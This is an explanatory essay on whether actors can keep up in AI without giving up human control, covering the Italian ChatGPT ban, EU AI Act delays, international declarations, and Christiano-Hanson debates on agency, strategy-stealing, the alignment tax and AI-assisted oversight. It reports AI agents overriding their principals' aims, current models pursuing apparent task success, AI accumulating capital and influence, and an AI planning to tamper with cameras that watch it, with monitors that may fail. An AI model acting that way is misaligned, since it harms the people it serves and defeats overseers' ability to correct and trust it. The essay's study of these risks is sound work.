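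Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, but did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones did more and better work without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day in the first two working days, after which the difference shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to answers they couldn't tell were wrong. The result replaced their earlier finding, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that output in a smaller sample of professional users had fallen by about half for two days.

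Investors were more worried. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, found that during the ban, shares of the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares of those least exposed. Losing one chatbot for a month could hardly reduce a company's value by that much. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules afterward, so the relative fall in share prices is a better measure of their expectations than of lost work.

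We can't learn much from either study about a country that seriously holds back. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many got around the block with software that hid their location. The chatbot of early 2023 was also far less capable than the systems of late 2026. The programmers' results show only that a short, incomplete ban on an early tool did not visibly harm their output.

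### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, would do more to preserve human judgment than a ban on one chatbot. It classes AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organizations that use them must assign competent staff to do so. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products.

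The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a new law delays them by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to December 2, 2027, and by 12 months for AI built into products, to August 2, 2028. The law took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, called it a decisive step "towards a more competitive European Union". The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the proposal as part of an agenda to boost competitiveness.

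The delay also had a more practical cause. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisors were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. Companies would have had to meet duties before they had detailed instructions for doing so. But the law also permanently weakens one duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. People who don't understand a system are unlikely to catch its mistakes, so this change could make human oversight a formality.

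Competition did not make the EU retreat everywhere. The same law bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives developers less time to make AI-generated content recognizable. The episode is good evidence that fear of falling behind can weaken a common rule before it applies, but it can't show that the rule would have made Europe fall behind, because Europe never tried it.

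### What states have agreed to do together

In November 2026, governments took some steps toward holding back together, but most of them concern information and testing.

On November 9, nine states and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Britain, Japan and Canada among the states and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating the most capable models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training. These commitments do not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a developer may build it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration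 is too weak.

The United States and China did not sign, so a cautious government in Paris or Tokyo gets no assurance about the two countries it is most likely to fall behind. Some leading American companies did make promises that their government would not. The American approach leaves more to companies. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

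At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres can't compel any state to join, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the governments that stayed out of the Paris declaration.

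A state that holds back alone has most to fear in military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty. The United States has favoured non-binding rules, and Russia has also opposed binding ones. On November 24, Guterres told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

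He also said that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone. The leaders of the two main rivals, US President Joe Biden and China's Xi Jinping, had already affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. Both countries have strong reasons to want this, since neither gains from a nuclear war that a machine starts by mistake. But their statement set up no inspections, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a general was making the decision or merely approving what an AI system recommended.

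## Options between refusing AI and giving up control

Premise 5 of Christiano's argument is that no alternative keeps both control and performance. If it is false, a state or firm can avoid falling behind without handing its decisions to proxy-optimizing AI. It might delegate on terms that limit its losses, as people do with lawyers who know more law than they do. It might also use intent-aligned AI, or let AI improve decisions that people continue to make. A general who approves every AI recommendation without understanding it has given up the decision, but could keep it, and perhaps decide better than before, by using AI to question the recommendations.

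### Hiring someone cleverer than you

Economists call a person who hires help the principal and the helper the agent. The principal-agent problem arises because the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. A homeowner can't tell whether a repair needed four hours, so a plumber may earn an agency rent, which is pay beyond the least they would have accepted for the job. The homeowner can also lose without the plumber gaining, such as by putting off a repair for fear of being cheated.

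Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treats Christiano's story as a claim about these losses. Hanson expected them to grow roughly in proportion to the work done, so if AI lets people do twice as much, both their gains and their losses to their agents would about double. A catastrophe would require the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people ended up worse off, and Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to support that.

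Suppose a steward makes an estate yield $100,000 a year and keeps $10,000 of it by padding the bills. A cleverer steward makes it yield $200,000 and keeps $20,000. The owner's income rises from $90,000 to $180,000, even though the second steward takes twice as much. The owner would be worse off with the second steward only if he took more than $110,000.

According to Hanson, economists have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide more of what they do, when luck affects results, when nobody else could do the job, and when they can coordinate with one another. Economists have not found that cleverness alone makes agents worse. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents extract are usually modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better,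 on average, with abler advisers to choose from.

If Hanson is right, refusing AI still puts an actor behind, but using it does little harm. In the earlier payoff table, adopters lost control of 30% of what they owned. If they lose only 10% and both rivals adopt, each controls 45% of all wealth after 20 years. That is a smaller share than the 50% each would control if both refused, but total wealth is nearly four times as large. A rival who refuses alone still ends up with only 21%. Competition would then push people into adopting AI, which would be mostly good for them.

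### The kingdom next door

Christiano replied that the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. The rivalry becomes too complex for a child to follow, so the child has to defer more and more to the advisers at home. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both lose because the agents available to them become more capable.

Such a model is easy to write if the two kings are only fighting over something that already exists. Suppose they share a province equally, and a king with clever advisers can take most of it from a king without them. If both hire advisers, the province stays equally divided, but each king loses a tenth of his half to his advisers. If the advisers also double the harvest, both kings come out ahead. Hanson's optimism is therefore more plausible where AI mainly produces new things, and Christiano's worry is more plausible where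 AI mainly wins things from other people, as in war, advertising and lawsuits.

Standard agency models leave out this effect because they treat what the principal would get without an agent as fixed. In these models, the principal can always turn the contract down, so hiring can't leave them worse off. But in a competition, the principal would get less without an agent once a rival hires one.

Christiano also pointed out that in the usual models, the principal is as rational as the agent. Secret information is a standard source of rents, and he thought an agent who can work out things the principal can't should cause the same trouble. Hanson answered that only certain information matters, such as how hard the agent works, and that existing models with less rational principals do not produce huge rents.

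Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched for such models in 2020, asked specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Economists more often study a capable firm dealing with a less capable worker or customer. Carlier and Davidson also found that results depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so a modest rent in one setting is weak evidence of a modest rent in another. The literature therefore neither supports nor contradicts Christiano.

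They noted that rents might rise or fall. Work that is harder to monitor tends to raise them, while competition between agents lowers them. AI is easy to copy, so a principal could ask several systems to bid for the same job. This works only if the systems really compete, and Wei Dai had suggested in a comment on Christiano's 2019 post that copies of one AI would find it unusually easy to cooperate.

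In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the aims of the person they were working for. The weaker GPT-3.5 responded more to differences in what each side knew, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. A comparison of two old models can't establish a trend, but it shows that AI agents can have this problem.

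### Advisers who took the throne

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took up Hanson's example in May 2019 and listed child monarchs whose advisers had removed them. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator took over. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents who face courts, rivals and police, and that some agents take everything when they can get away with it.

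Armstrong noted that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that if child and adult rulers lost their thrones equally often, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability doesn't make agents more dangerous, but Armstrong did not compare the rates. His examples are better evidence that the principal's safety depends on who can punish the agent. A hospital that delegates to AI today can cancel the contract or sue the supplier. Those protections would weaken if AI also ran the courts and advised the regulators.

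Carlier and Davidson thought people would notice if they could no longer enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using the systems. This is plausible for a single hospital with a bad supplier, but much less plausible for a country that can no longer function without AI, or one whose rivals would gain if it stopped using AI.

Christiano's story doesn't require unusually large rents, because agents can save what they keep. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year, and AI systems manage it and keep a tenth of the return on people's capital. People spend enough that their own wealth grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything. After about 32 years, the AI systems hold as much as people do, although people are about two and a half times as rich as at the start. If people also reinvested everything, the AI systems would take about 76 years to catch up.

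This calculation assumes that AI systems can own property, or control it in practice, and that they have a use for it later. A system that its owner switches off after each job can't save anything. Hanson recognized the worry that useful AI might earn, save and eventually control most capital, but thought Christiano feared something else. Christiano answered that the two outcomes were not very different. They therefore disagreed partly about whether to count lost income or, as Christiano does, lost relative influence.

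### Copying a rival's methods

An intent-aligned AI does not try to pad its bills or build up its own influence, but it also has to keep up with systems that serve other goals. Christiano's strategy-stealing essay explains why it might be able to keep up, using an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%.

Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, Christiano divides the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together keep 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence.

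The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't involve theft or spying. A group's AI searches for good plans the same way the rival AI does, but the proceeds go to the group.

Some strategies are open to a majority but not to a minority. For example, a group can prefer to trade with people who share its values, which works better for the larger group. Christiano adds that a majority can often stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying its strategy. A lone hospital or a small cautious state can't count on either advantage, but it can still copy the methods of a rival its own size.

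Copying rivals fails without aligned AI, because a very capable unaligned system helps only people whose goals match its own. Today's systems have subtler faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that they pursue something like apparent success at a task, mostly because of a jumble of motivations that worked well in training rather than a coherent hidden goal. It predicts that this will eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixes it. People who copy their rivals by using such systems also copy the tendency to pursue a proxy.

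Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would get into that position. He worried about futures in which people failed to solve alignment and used unaligned AI anyway. In those futures, he expected the AI to end up with most of the resources.

Copying a rival's strategy can fail even with aligned AI. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat. People also have to stay alive, so a rival can threaten their food supply or release a disease. And if an AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by persuading the owner to want something else. Christiano thought the assumption that copying works was not strictly true but close enough to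 reason from, provided people then looked for cases where it fails.

### What an aligned system costs

Aligned AI may be available but slower, more expensive or less capable than unaligned AI, a disadvantage known as the alignment tax. In a 2019 talk, Christiano described the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use unaligned AI. If nobody can build a useful aligned system, people have to choose between unaligned AI and none, as stated in premise 5. Between these extremes, researchers can try to lower the tax, and governments or companies can agree that everyone will use aligned AI despite the tax.

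The model of shares shows how much the size of the tax matters. In this table, a cautious group and its rivals start with equal wealth, and the rivals grow by 10% a year.

| What the cautious group uses | Its yearly growth | Its share after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI with a small tax | 9% | 45% | 39% |
| Aligned AI with a large tax | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| No AI | 3% | 21% | 3.6% |

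The group falls behind its rivals in every row, because even a small reduction in growth compounds. But its rivals may control only part of what they own. Suppose, as in the earlier payoff table, that anyone who uses unaligned AI keeps control of 70% of their wealth. Over 20 years, the group would then do better with aligned AI than with its rivals' AI if aligned AI let it grow by more than about 6.6% a year. Over 50 years, it would need about 8.6%. Accepting fairly large reductions in growth is therefore worthwhile if the competition is short, or if unaligned AI leaves its users in control of much less than 70% of their wealth.

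The first measurements of the tax were encouraging. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The model got worse at some standard tests, but mixing in some of its original training removed most of the decline. People also preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, so for most customers this kind of alignment made the product better.

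But these researchers measured how well the models pleased their raters, and a system can please its raters without trying to do what they want. The tax on real intent alignment is still unknown because nobody has a method that reliably achieves it. The overhead of monitoring an imperfect system is easier to measure, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

### Leaving the long-term planning to people

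Wei Dai thought an aligned system might be much less competitive because of the feature that makes it safe. Christiano wanted AI that serves its user's short-term preferences, including the wish to stay informed and in control, and doesn't pursue its own idea of the user's ultimate good. A rival AI with a fixed long-term goal can plan directly for that goal. If the aligned AI depends on its user to decide what will matter in 20 years, it is at a disadvantage because the user is a much weaker planner.

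Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is gaining better positions and still have no way to respond except to let another program choose all the moves. The same could happen outside chess if people overlook the value of a location, a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop.

Christiano answered that he meant broader instructions than "start a car company", such as asking the AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure that the user stays in control of it. The AI would then draw on everything its rivals know about which resources will be useful. If the user would expect the rivals' resources to prove more valuable, a system that served the user well would go after them too.

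Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The preferences seemed narrow enough for a person to check when Christiano argued that the AI was safe, but broad enough to cover almost any plan when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what users would want after careful reflection, which may differ from what they say now. He thought his proposal's biggest problems were elsewhere, but he left the point unsettled and said he might be missing something.

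The dispute matters most to an actor that insists on understanding every plan before approving it, because such an actor must reject plans it can't understand even if its AI is perfectly aligned. To use those plans safely, people need some way to judge plans they couldn't have devised themselves.

### Using AI to judge AI

Commenting under Christiano's 2019 post, Shah wrote that the first part of the story seemed to assume that human reasoning would not improve. He thought people would probably use better AI to improve their reasoning, and he somewhat expected this to solve the problem by default. In his newsletter, he compared this use of AI to the way paper and the internet had already helped people think.

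Carl Shulman also doubted that a slow decline like the one in Part I would leave people partly in control for long. He argued in the same discussion that if people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation caused by maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

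Christiano replied to neither comment directly, but he had already told Shulman that partly aligned AI might hold off the worst failures for a long time. An AI that planned to tamper with the cameras watching it would usually have to take several steps first, and a weaker AI could spot some of them and give the plan a lower rating. He expected this defence to fail eventually, though quite late. It might fail because, as his post explains, a defender needs to understand more than the systems it is trying to catch. Once those systems are smarter than people, the defender must also be an AI, and its training can favour the same bad behaviour.

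Another commenter, SoerenMind, argued that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so Shulman's plan is most likely to work if people can check the answers. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a more hopeful version of this point. The essay is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, and proposes doing a huge amount of it to help automate the more conceptual work safely. This research would make people better at judging the conceptual work, although the first steps would still be biased towards whatever is easiest to check.

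Some evidence suggests that AI can help people judge questions they couldn't answer alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for different answers to a question about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but they could see quotations that the researchers' software had verified. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The method worked partly because the judges could rely on the verified quotations, and they might have nothing comparable in a debate about what makes a good society.

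An AI adviser trained to persuade can make people's judgment worse. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So whether AI improves a voter's judgment depends on what its developer rewards, and a developer can measure whether a voter has changed their mind much faster than whether they are better informed.

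### People with AI against AI alone

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Across Google as a whole, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% more recently, with developers reviewing the results, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

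This is good evidence that a company can keep people involved and stay near the front of a very competitive industry, but weaker evidence that those people are in control. A programmer who tells an AI what to build has steered the change, even if nobody later reads the code carefully. The 88% figure also describes what the work needed, not what the company would choose if AI could do it all. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. As that help improves, the figure could fall without anyone deciding to give up control.

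Experiments suggest that people add most where they are still better than the AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

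In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. On this test, a hospital that let its doctors consult the AI would have gained almost nothing over one that refused it, and would have done much worse than one that delegated the cases to the AI.

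Dividing work better between AI and people can keep people involved and improve the result. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with nearly 106,000 women, AI estimated the risk in each scan. One radiologist then read each scan, or two if it was among the riskiest, whereas normally two read every scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, with 44% fewer readings. The clinics gained because AI directed the radiologists' attention to the scans that needed it most.

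All these experiments score people and machines against a known right answer. They therefore provide little evidence about the hard-to-measure goals in Christiano's right-hand column, where a person's main contribution may be to notice that a high score no longer reflects the goal. A doctor who lowers the AI's accuracy on test cases might still be the only one to ask whether a patient wants the treatment.

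Human review also becomes a larger handicap as AI gets faster. Suppose a piece of work takes eight hours to do and two to check. If AI does the work ten times faster, a firm that keeps the check finishes in 2.8 hours, while a firm that drops it finishes in 0.8. However fast AI gets, the first firm will still need at least two hours unless it speeds up the checking too. The delay may not matter for a drug that needs years of trials, but it could be decisive in trading or cyberdefence.

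Checking a random sample costs much less. If an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them badly wrong, a firm that checks 300 decisions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. The firm hands over nearly all the individual decisions but can still find out how the system behaves and replace it. This works only if reviewers can recognize a bad decision and the system can't tell which decisions they will check.
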